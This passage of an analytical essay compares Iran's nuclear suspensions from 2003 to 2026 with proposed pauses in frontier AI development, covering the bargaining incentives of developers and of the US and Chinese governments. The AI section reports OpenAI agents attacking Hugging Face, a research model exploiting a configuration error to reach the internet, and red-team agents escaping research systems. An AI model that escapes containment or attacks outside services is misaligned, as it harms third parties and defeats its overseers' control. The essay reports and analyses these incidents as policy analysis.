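The Europeans soon tried to widen the suspension, and Iran agreed in Brussels early in 2004 to stop more of the work. According to MEMRI, an institute that translates Middle Eastern media, this agreement broke down after the IAEA's board condemned Iran for violations and poor cooperation. Iran then resumed some of the suspended work and claimed that Europe had not kept its side of the agreement. In September the board threatened to send the case to the Security Council unless Iran stopped everything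 by 25 November. Iran signed the Paris Agreement ten days before the deadline.

### Why the Paris Agreement broke down

The Paris Agreement closed the gaps. In the text the IAEA circulated, Iran agreed to stop making or importing centrifuges and their parts, to do no work on separating plutonium, and to halt all tests and production at conversion plants, including the one at Isfahan.

Inspectors could verify these steps within days, but most of what Europe offered would come later. Talks on a trade agreement would resume once inspectors had confirmed the suspension, and the three governments would support opening talks on Iran's entry to the World Trade Organization. The larger benefits, "firm guarantees" of nuclear, technological and economic cooperation and "firm commitments" on security, would be part of a final agreement that nobody had yet written. A European diplomat told Kerr that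 cooperation might include guaranteed reactor fuel from abroad, a replacement for Iran's heavy-water reactor and investment in its oil and gas industry. In his speech, Rouhani had already dismissed European offers of trade and investment, saying they would bring no immediate benefit and take a long time to conclude.

The clause calling the suspension voluntary protected Iran's claim to a legal right to enrich. It also gave the Europeans notice that the suspension might not last. PBS (2004) reported that month that Iran could resume enrichment if the talks failed and that Rouhani had ruled out ending the programme completely.

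In March 2005 Iran proposed to resume enrichment on a limited scale under close IAEA monitoring, and the Europeans refused. Jenkins considers this refusal the essential cause of the breakdown, because it led Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, to think that Europe wanted the suspension to last indefinitely. Jenkins's accounts of what the Europeans understood don't quite agree. In the same article he writes that they knew full well Khamenei had never intended to concede an indefinite halt. In Common Dreams' *US Rejected 2005 Iranian Offer Ensuring No Nuclear Weapons* (2012), he says they had not fully realised that Iran would refuse to trade enrichment for a settlement, and had believed that enough incentives, combined with the threat of the Security Council, would make it give in.

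Khamenei then told Rouhani to restart Isfahan, which Iran had been very reluctant to include in the suspension. He made this decision while Rouhani was still running the talks, before the new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, replaced the negotiating team that August.

Iran notified the IAEA of the restart in early August. The three governments objected in a memorandum (EU3 (2005)) that restarting would be inconsistent with the suspension the IAEA's board had requested. The IAEA's *Communication dated 8 August 2005 received from the Resident Representatives of France* (2005) contains their proposal for a long-term agreement, in a letter dated 5 August. The proposal offered nuclear, scientific, economic and diplomatic cooperation and asked Iran to halt enrichment and plutonium extraction, according to Michael Singh, a former White House official, in *Iran Nuclear Talks* (2013). The Europeans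 acknowledged a right to peaceful nuclear energy but no specific right to enrich, and Iran gave this as its reason for rejecting the offer. Singh adds that Iran had less reason to fear an American attack by then, because the United States was in difficulty in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Iran ended the suspension in stages. It resumed uranium conversion in August 2005 but left its centrifuges idle until early 2006. In February the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, and in April Ahmadinejad announced that Iran had enriched uranium to 3.5%. The Council made suspension compulsory that July, but Iran ignored the order.

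### Should Iran have suspended first?

The United States offered in 2006 to join the talks if Iran first suspended enrichment again. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Why Iran Should Suspend First*, George Perkovich and Pierre Goldschmidt support this demand, arguing that a suspension was a way to build confidence and did not prejudge the outcome. The IAEA's board had called for it nine times since September 2003, so the demand was not just American. Iran had violated its inspection agreement over two decades, and after more than three years of investigation the IAEA still could not say whether the programme was entirely peaceful. ElBaradei described the suspension as "a probation period" before Iran could exercise its full rights.

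Iran saw the demand to suspend enrichment as settling the main question before negotiations began. The journalist Seymour Hersh described it the same way in an article to which Perkovich and Goldschmidt replied. Iran claimed a right to enrich under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had suspended voluntarily, so in its view it had broken no obligation by resuming. After nearly two years of that earlier suspension, the offer it received still required it to give up enrichment.

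The two sides also disagreed about why Iran's case went to the Security Council. Iran argued that the only reason was that it had resumed research it had suspended voluntarily. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) calls this incorrect, because the IAEA's statute requires the board to report non-compliance, and the breaches in ElBaradei's report of November 2003 came before the suspension ended. This seems legally right, but Jenkins writes that the Europeans had the 2003 report forwarded only after Iran's restart, which they thought released them from their side of the Tehran bargain.

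Perkovich and Goldschmidt concede that all the governments involved hoped to persuade Iran to give up enrichment for good. If the party asked to suspend a capability knows this, it will find it hard to believe that a suspension leaves the outcome open. They discuss a 12-month limit on the suspension, which would have let Iran test whether the other side was serious, but they would grant it only if Iran accepted inspections beyond its formal obligations.

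Jenkins thinks the parties should have tied the end of the suspension to the IAEA's investigation. He thinks most governments would have accepted civilian enrichment once inspectors could confirm that Iran had declared all its nuclear material and plants. Iran could then have helped end the suspension through its own conduct. But an investigation can go on for years, as this one had, and a suspension that lasts until inspectors are satisfied may feel indefinite to the country under investigation.

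### Fuel offers and a growing programme

Iran was now negotiating with the United States, Russia and China as well as the three European countries. In 2006 the six powers offered Iran help with light-water reactors and a reserve of up to five years' supply of nuclear fuel. Iran did not accept the offer, which would have replaced the fuel from enrichment but not the bargaining power or insurance that enrichment gave it.

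In 2009 the six powers proposed a swap. Iran would send most of its low-enriched uranium abroad and, about a year later, receive finished fuel for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. Iran accepted, then backed out and asked for a simultaneous exchange on its own soil. That would have protected Iran if the fuel never came, but it would also have kept the uranium in the country during the year when the other governments most wanted it gone. Iran then began enriching uranium to nearly 20% itself.

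Singh describes how the demand for a full suspension eroded over these years. The United States joined the talks in 2008 without a full suspension in place. In 2009 it implicitly accepted that Iran would keep enriching to 5%, and by February 2013 the six powers were focusing on enrichment above that level. Singh argues that Iran had learned that holding out brought better offers. He also points out that the effects of sanctions fade, while nuclear progress is hard to undo.

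By November 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, almost forty times the 500 in Rouhani's speech. The governments had refused that smaller, monitored programme in March 2005, though nobody can say whether Iran would have kept to it if they had accepted.

### The partial freeze of 2013

The interim agreement of November 2013, called the Joint Plan of Action, stopped enrichment above 5% and let Iran continue below that level. The level matters because the early stages of enrichment take most of the effort. Engineers measure this effort in separative work. They give each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

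V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln[(1 − x)/x]

The work needed equals the total value of the product and the waste minus the total value of the raw material. The table shows this work for enriching natural uranium to 90% uranium-235, assuming that the plant's waste contains 0.3% uranium-235 and that the plant reuses leftovers from the later stages.

| Uranium already enriched to | Share of the work already done |
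|---|---|
| 3.5% | 72% |
| 5% | 78% |
| 20% | 92% |
| 60% | 98% |

A country with a stock of 20% enriched uranium has 8% of the work of reaching weapons grade left, while one starting from 5% has 22% left, nearly three times as much. Eliminating Iran's 20% stock therefore gave the six powers some time even though the enrichment plants stayed open. Albright's estimate of the time gained was smaller than this ratio suggests, because the stock was too small for a whole bomb.

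The agreement took effect on 20 January 2014, when inspectors confirmed that Iran had stopped enriching uranium above 5%. As part of the sanctions relief, Iran could withdraw $4.2 billion of its own money from restricted accounts abroad in eight instalments over six months. Two instalments of $450 million each depended on progress in diluting Iran's near-20% enriched uranium. The instalments averaged about $525 million, so neither side had much at stake in any one of them.

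In July 2014 the parties extended the agreement to late November for another $2.8 billion, and then to the end of June 2015 at $700 million a month, the same rate as in the first six months. Because the rate stayed constant, the parties did not bargain over the price again at each renewal, although Iran accepted a few further technical steps. They reached a final agreement on 14 July 2015, and the interim limits stayed in force until it took effect the following January.

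The freeze was probably acceptable mainly because it was partial. Iran kept its plants running and its staff employed, and it did not have to concede the right to enrich before the final deal. The other governments got more frequent inspections and a stop to the most worrying work. Iran also received payments during the talks, whereas most of the benefits in the Paris Agreement depended on a final settlement.

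Circumstances also favoured a deal. By 2013 sanctions had cut deeply into Iran's oil income, and Rouhani had just become president on a promise to seek relief. DW's *Iran 'not expanding nuclear sites'*, published just before the agreement, reports that Iran had stopped expanding its sites, though it was still enriching. Because part of the restraint came before the payments, the terms may do more to explain why the freeze lasted than why Iran wanted one.

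Singh warned in October 2013 that a deal allowing limited enrichment would probably not last beyond the short term. He argued that Iran would not be honest about its past weapons research, that inspectors would struggle to rule out a secret plant, and that Iran could expel them and resume at any time. He wanted a full suspension instead. The interim agreement held until negotiators replaced it with another deal, which the United States was the first to leave.

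### How the final deal came apart

The 2015 agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, capped enrichment at 3.67% and lifted the main nuclear sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, objecting among other things that the deal did not limit Iran's missiles. IAEA inspectors were still reporting at the time that Iran was within the deal's limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then exceeded them step by step, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

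For Iran, the withdrawal was evidence that a president's promise might not last beyond the next election. By the earlier calculation, a holder that sees a 50% chance of such a promise being kept needs to be offered twice the compensation it would accept from a reliable partner. A promise approved by Congress would be more durable, but in May 2025, 52 senators and 177 members of the House wrote to Trump rejecting any deal that let Iran enrich. Iran could therefore get Congress's approval only by giving up enrichment, which it had refused to do for twenty years.

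The 2015 deal also had a snapback rule, under which any remaining member could restore UN sanctions without a new vote in the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany invoked it on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. They had a strong case because Iran was far above the deal's limits, but their right to use the rule was also due to expire that October. When an enforcement power has an expiry date, the governments that hold it are under pressure to use it before then, even if negotiations might still produce something.

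In September, while the sanctions were still pending, Iran agreed with the IAEA in Cairo to restart inspections. Iran International's *Iran says Tehran-Washington message exchanges continue, not talks* reports that after the snapback it was unclear whether Iran would comply. Days before the sanctions returned, Khamenei had ruled out talks with the United States, calling them a "dead end", according to Iran International. From Iran's point of view, the United States had left the deal without penalty, and Iran was then punished under the deal's own enforcement rule.

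### Proposals and attacks, 2025–2026

The third round began in April 2025, after Trump wrote to Khamenei and gave Iran 60 days to reach a deal. An Iranian news outlet reported that Iran proposed to proceed in stages, first lowering enrichment to 3.67% temporarily in exchange for access to frozen funds and permission to export oil. Later it would accept permanent limits and wider inspections as more sanctions ended. Iran would take its least reversible step, sending its highly enriched uranium abroad, only at the last stage, when Congress's approval of the agreement would make the American commitment hardest to break.

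Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, said publicly in May that Iran must end enrichment permanently and dismantle its plants. Khamenei called the demand excessive and outrageous. Unnamed Iranian officials said their government had proposed a consortium with Arab states that would enrich uranium jointly and take American investment. Witkoff denied that the two sides were discussing it. A consortium could put foreign staff inside the plants, which would make it harder to divert uranium secretly. But the Iranian government could seize the plants if they were in Iran, and it would depend on its neighbours for fuel if they were abroad.

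Press reports on the later talks also described proposals for a halt of 15 to 20 years. Though formally temporary, such a halt would be much closer to a permanent limit than to the suspensions of 2003 and 2013. For a country that discounts the future by 10% a year, the right to resume after 15 years is worth about a fifth of the same right today, and after 20 years about an eighth. Most of the specialists would also have retired or moved to other work by then.

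Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, just after Trump's deadline passed, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month. Talks resumed in February 2026. On 28 February, the United States and Israel began a much larger war, in which they killed Khamenei. A ceasefire took hold in early April.

The attacks weakened Iran's fallback, which in the bargaining model should have made it more willing to accept a suspension. But because both campaigns began during a period of negotiation, they also made it harder for Iran to believe that restraint would keep it safe, which is an extreme form of Pauly's assurance dilemma.

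### The June memorandum and the dispute over who moves first

Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June 2026 to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes the draft that unnamed American officials read to journalists. Under the draft, Iran would at a minimum dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them.

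Diluting uranium would be harder to reverse than waiving sanctions. If Iran diluted its 60% uranium to 5%, the enrichment work remaining to reach weapons grade would rise from 2% of the total to 22%, and Iran would need working centrifuges to do it. A president could end a sanctions waiver with a signature. But a waiver was worth a great deal to a country under blockade, and dilution would leave the uranium in Iran.

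The memorandum gave the two governments 60 days, until 17 August, to agree on the nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Fighting resumed within about three weeks of the signing, after Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and the deadline passed without a final agreement.

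By the autumn the argument was largely about who should act first. Press reports in October described a draft in which the parties would proceed step by step, with verification along the way, and China might act as guarantor. A Chinese guarantee would not depend on Congress or an American election. But Iran's main fear was another attack, and China had not prevented the attacks of 2025 or 2026.

In November the talks were deadlocked again. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* cites an Al Arabiya English report based on one unnamed senior source, who said Washington wanted a clear roadmap and written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment. Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* repeats the claim from the same source, so it is not independent confirmation.

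In an interview with a state-run newspaper, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said he was open to negotiating over Iran's uranium enriched to 60% but would not send it abroad. The head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has taken the same position, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Araghchi thought a fair formula on enrichment was possible within a wider settlement that included assurances against another war. He asked what the point of an agreement would be "if it is violated two months later and war resumes".

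Each government was asking for assurance about the future before taking its own risk. Iran's uranium was also among the last things it could still trade. If Iran sent the uranium abroad and the bombing then resumed, it could not get the material back, but it could dilute the uranium in stages and stop if the other side did not keep its commitments.

In early December 2026 there was still no final agreement. At a conference in Doha on 5 December, Araghchi called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations and said Iran's plan to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and end hostilities was still on offer. He first wanted to be confident that the Americans were serious. Xinhua reports that on the same day an Iranian naval commander said the strait remained closed and Iran would break the American blockade. He put traffic at five or six ships a day, down from more than 3,600 a month before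 the war. The strait had become a second bargaining asset, and perhaps an easier one to trade in steps, since Iran could reopen it and later threaten ships again.

### Comparing the three episodes

Iran ended a full suspension that promised most of its rewards for later and resumed work, but it kept to a partial freeze that brought payments every few weeks. In the third round, it refused to give up its stockpile in exchange for promises from a government that had left the last deal and attacked Iran during talks. This pattern fits the bargaining theory well, but the terms were not the only thing that changed between rounds.

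| Circumstance | 2003–2005 | 2013–2015 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's programme | Hundreds of centrifuges | About 19,000 centrifuges | A stock of 60% uranium and bombed plants |
| Sanctions | No UN sanctions over the programme | Severe limits on oil and banking | Severe sanctions, then a naval blockade |
| Threat of force | High in 2003, lower by 2005 | Present but not carried out | Two wars |
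| American president | Bush | Obama | Trump |

Three cases with this many differences are too few to isolate the effect of instalments or of a partial freeze. Stronger sanctions, a new Iranian president or an American government more willing to accept enrichment could each account for much of the success in 2013. The episodes are also not independent, since Iranian politicians still argue about the first one. In May 2025 the hardline newspaper Kayhan wrote that European promises had misled Rouhani's team for more than two years, according to Iran International's *Kayhan slams Rouhani over nuclear remarks, accuses him of past concessions* (2025). Rouhani had said that the 2005 election changed the country's nuclear course.

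Changes within a single episode are more informative because fewer things changed at once. In the spring of 2005, the same Iranian negotiators were working under the same agreement, and the order to restart Isfahan followed Europe's refusal to let Iran resume on a small scale. This supports the idea that the holder of a capability stops cooperating when it concludes that a temporary halt will become permanent, although the account relies heavily on what diplomats remembered years later. Neither Kayhan's explanation nor Rouhani's fits these events well, but Kayhan's fits better because the decision came before the new government took over the talks.

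Iran's behavior after the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 provides similar evidence. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, while the remaining members could still hope to preserve some of the deal's benefits, and exceeded the limits gradually once those benefits had shrunk. If Iran had only been waiting for an excuse, it would probably have moved faster.

These episodes don't show whether Iran wanted a weapon, fuel or only the option of a weapon. Singh thought Iran mainly wanted to keep the option open, and he noted that it had turned down badly needed relief so that it could keep producing uranium for which it had little civilian use. If he was right, foreign fuel could not have replaced what Iran valued most. The episodes also don't show whether Iran would have maintained a full suspension in exchange for benefits delivered in advance, with a firm date for resuming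 enrichment, because no government ever offered it those terms.

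## Why do AI companies and governments decline to pause, and what could replace what they give up?

An AI pause would usually stop developers from training stronger models but leave existing models in use. In training, a developer runs large amounts of data through thousands of chips to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Customers then use the finished model, which runs on similar chips. The equivalent for Iran would have been to stop its centrifuges but keep using the uranium it had already enriched.

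### How an AI pause differs from a nuclear suspension

A developer that keeps its chips and staff can restart quickly. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 and resumed 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company used the time to find and fix security flaws, so the restart itself can't have taken long. By contrast, the United States would need two to three years to prepare a fully instrumented nuclear test.

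In the worked example of the bargaining model, a holder that can restart at once loses only 0.02 by pausing, but the example assumes that nobody else is building in the meantime. An AI developer that pauses alone could lose more, because its rivals keep building. If it starts with a six-month lead, it will be two months ahead after a four-month pause and six months behind after a year-long one, however fast it restarts.

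Compute can also keep growing during the pause. The 2013 agreement barred Iran from installing more centrifuges, but a halt to training doesn't by itself stop anyone from building data centres. President Trump said in November that he would keep pushing for their construction, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Suppose a developer's compute doubles every year, and a training run that takes six months today takes three months on twice the compute. After a one-year pause, the developer finishes the model in month 15 instead of month 6, a delay of only nine months. A breakout at the end of the pause would also be faster than one at the start. Negotiators could stop construction too, but restarting work on a half-built data centre takes much longer than restarting a training run, so developers would resist a construction halt more.

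A leader that stopped training AI models but kept selling access to its existing ones would continue to help rivals catch up, unlike a country that idles its centrifuges. Rivals can collect a model's answers and train their own model on them, a technique called distillation. In a spring 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing them, according to the Los Angeles Times. If both sides had agreed to stop training, distillation would breach the agreement, but it would probably be hard to detect because it needs less compute than training a frontier model from scratch.

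AI training may also endanger the developer and its own country. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A holder that takes such risks seriously has its own reason to stop, but stopping alone removes only the danger from its own models. For example, if five developers contribute equally to a danger that harms each of them by 0.1, one that stops alone reduces the harm to itself by 0.02.

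The holder also has to believe in the danger. Trump said in September that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a hoax", according to the Financial Express article *'China has no guardrails'*.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic, an American developer whose founders thought other companies took safety too lightly, first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company once committed to pausing development if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

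Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful companies would decide how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones could no longer study safety properly. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

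Anthropic dropped its obligation to pause. In its list of changes for version 3.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. The policy now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

On this account, Anthropic is like the honest holder in the first section, which would stop if it could count on the other side. There is some reason to doubt this, because a developer that wanted to keep selling better models would say much the same. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, argues in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* that American companies say they can't slow down because of China, although the fiercest pressure comes from one another. But she also notes that Anthropic said in June that slowing development "would likely be a good thing". Anthropic's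 response to a rule that bound all its competitors would be better evidence of its motives than either statement.

The change also made other promises less believable. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some now consider every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. That hurts the companies, because a joint pause would require each to trust the others' promises.

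A joint pause could also violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals to delay better products closely resembles an agreement to limit output. Good intentions are a weak defence, since in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A company may still pause alone, which Anthropic considers self-defeating, or obey a government order that applies to everyone. A pause that covered competitors would therefore be safest legally if a government imposed it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow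 down without regulators' involvement.

### Why Washington declines

American officials say that pausing would mean losing to China. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). That month Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins", using his preferred term for AI (Los Angeles Times, *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, 2026). He also rejected calls from the heads of several AI companies for slower development and new rules, saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation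 despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

Trump had softened by November. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, as long as regulation did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen later that month, he announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details. After returning from the same trip, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (reported in Arabic in Al Bayan's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep military AI decisions in human hands*).

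None of these statements includes an offer to stop training. If the winner of the race takes everything, as Trump says, anything offered in exchange for pausing would have to be worth nearly as much as winning, and nobody could supply that. The only acceptable pause would then be one in which China verifiably stopped too. But the statements are also political arguments. ChinaTechNews.com notes that Trump has aimed similar warnings at Americans who want to restrict data centres. Their opposition gives him a reason to make the race sound as decisive as possible.

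### Why Beijing is suspicious

China's Foreign Ministry has objected to how Americans talk about slowing AI development, but it has neither accepted nor rejected a pause. On 14 September, Reuters asked it about calls for slower development and about a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. A spokesman replied that threat narratives and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the ministry was responding to the framing and took no position on any particular way of slowing down. He said Beijing was likely to judge Amodei's proposal partly by its effect on the competition, because Amodei had combined it with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China.

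Chinese officials had the same suspicion in 2024, when a large American delegation went to Switzerland for talks on AI risk. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

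Sullivan himself gave them grounds for that view. *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (The Wire China, 2026) describes the "Sullivan doctrine", under which the United States tried to stay several generations ahead of China in semiconductors and AI. Sullivan is an American interpreting Chinese motives, but a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has also warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology.

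The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place. This objection applies even to a symmetrical pause, because if both countries stop today, the United States keeps its lead and China gives up its chance to catch up. In the worked example, two holders that stopped together each kept their share of a deal, but neither had expected to gain on the other.

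How much China would lose from a pause depends on what it is trying to build. Its government says it wants specialised systems for industry and does not seek an all-powerful superintelligence. If so, China would lose relatively little from a halt to frontier training. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks as an American official, doubts the government's account. He told the Los Angeles Times that China was behind because it lacked compute, not by design, and that some leaders of Chinese laboratories have said they may never catch up. A laboratory that expects never to catch up might welcome a pause by the leader, but it would also want the chips that could help it catch up.

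If Goldstein and Salib are right that Beijing won't accept second place in AI, and Trump means it when he says the United States won't either, no fixed ranking will satisfy both governments. A deal would have to let the ranking change or make it matter less.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI did pause some of its work in the summer and autumn of 2026, after a series of security failures and without being paid to. On 20 July the company reported that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught (OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a larger set of measures, several of which concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards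 for success.

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Length or end |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running in its research clusters with the ability to execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack in July | OpenAI restarted workloads one by one; many involving its Astra model were still on hold on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The attack, and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities | Two weeks, over by 18 August |
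| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same two developments | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access | 11 days, ending on 1 October |

OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Before the October restart, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

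These pauses show that AI companies sometimes stop without a substitute for what they give up. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the July attack alone probably cost $4–15 million (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)). The new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors.

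But OpenAI gave up very little of what makes the holder of a capability refuse to pause. An 11-day stop uses up about 6% of a six-month lead. None of the measures it described withdrew a model from customers, so its existing products could keep earning money. It kept its chips and staff, chose the restart date, and had no adversary waiting to use the delay against it in negotiations. Like a reactor operator shutting down after a leak, OpenAI also had its own reason to stop and repair its equipment, since another escape could have harmed more outsiders and damaged its reputation.

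The claim therefore needs to be narrower. A holder may stop without a substitute if the stop is short compared with its lead, it controls the restart, and it fears the consequences of continuing. A negotiated pause of a year or more, with the restart depending partly on a rival, would meet at most the last condition. OpenAI's pauses also gave competitors no reason to stop, because OpenAI could have resumed at any time.

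### Revenue from existing models

In a mutual pause, the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, and China would give up the chance to catch up. As with uranium, a substitute might replace the capability's ordinary benefits, the bargaining power it gives its holder, or the insurance it provides if talks fail.

By pausing, companies would mainly give up future income. Customers would replace much of it by continuing to pay for existing models, so the replacement would not depend on a rival's promise. American nuclear laboratories had a similar advantage when they built their own replacement for nuclear testing.

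A developer that pauses alone could lose the income as soon as a competitor releases a stronger model and customers switch. Investors have also paid for growth, and as Zhao points out, a company whose funding depends on showing growth has reason to release products faster. Chinese companies would find it harder to sustain a pause on their existing resources. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times in the spring that OpenAI was worth close to $800 billion and leading listed Chinese developers about $20 billion.

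Governments would worry about the chips that produce this revenue, because a data centre that runs models for customers can also train them. Each government might suspect that the other's commercial service was a cover for training. Revenue also doesn't give either government much bargaining power or insurance.

### Access to chips

American chips would give China much more. China could use them at once, and they would improve its position in later talks. Chips already installed in Chinese data centres would keep working if the talks collapsed. They are also easy to deliver in instalments, like the oil shipments to North Korea. Remler calls American export restrictions "the key obstacle to China's AI progress", so lifting them would be a large concession.

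Selling China advanced chips in return for a pause would give it the means to train stronger models, which the pause is supposed to prevent. Washington would also give up much of its own lead, because the American advantage rests largely on chips, as GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* points out. In November, American officials said export controls were not up for negotiation. A new rule that month required overseas data centres serving customers in China to identify those customers before they could get advanced chips. Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none.

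Beijing has its own reasons to doubt such an offer. Washington formally allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to Chinese buyers in January 2026, subject to a 25% export tax, then tightened other controls in November. China may also decline to buy. Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that no H200 sales were final and that Chinese policy was an impediment, according to The Washington Times' *Air Force One diplomacy could reopen China*. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that Washington's hope of keeping China dependent on American technology clashes with Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

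A narrower offer might suit both sides better. The United States could sell chips designed for running models and limit how many a buyer could connect for training. Chinese industry would get the AI services its government says it wants, and the United States would take a smaller risk. But someone would have to check how buyers used the chips, and the offer would do little to change China's position behind the United States in AI.

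### Shared benefits and joint safety research

The leading country could also share new medicines and other products of AI, or access to its best models, which would replace part of the service. But if the model runs on an American company's servers, the company can switch off access in seconds, so that access gives China no insurance. China would also have to send its questions and data to a rival. For the United States, any access gives China an opportunity to distill the model by training its own on the outputs. Handing over the model's weights would solve the problem of trust, because the leader couldn't take them back, but it would also give away the capability itself.

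Joint safety research would be easier to arrange. Bessent said in November that he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends technical exchanges on testing and risk assessment that require no binding commitments and do not cover export controls or access to American models.

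Research of this kind could partly answer Anthropic's objection that a developer that pauses loses its ability to study safety. A pause could exempt the experiments, much as the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, which gave nuclear scientists work to do. OpenAI did something similar in August when it moved safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems first. But this research is hard to distinguish from ordinary development. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a rival might suspect that the exempt experiments were disguised training. Sharing tests also reveals some of what each side's models can do.

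Joint research gives neither side bargaining power, and it insures only against accidents. It could still make a pause more attractive by showing both governments how dangerous continuing would be. Chinese interest in safety research seems to be growing. Thorbecke cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that the monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results alongside any release in the past year.

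### A promise by the leader not to exploit its lead

The party that is behind mainly needs insurance against what the leader might do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could provide it. The aim is to reduce the risk that a rival attacks first because it fears American AI. Under the paper's strategy of restraint, the United States would commit never to use AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it gained a decisive advantage.

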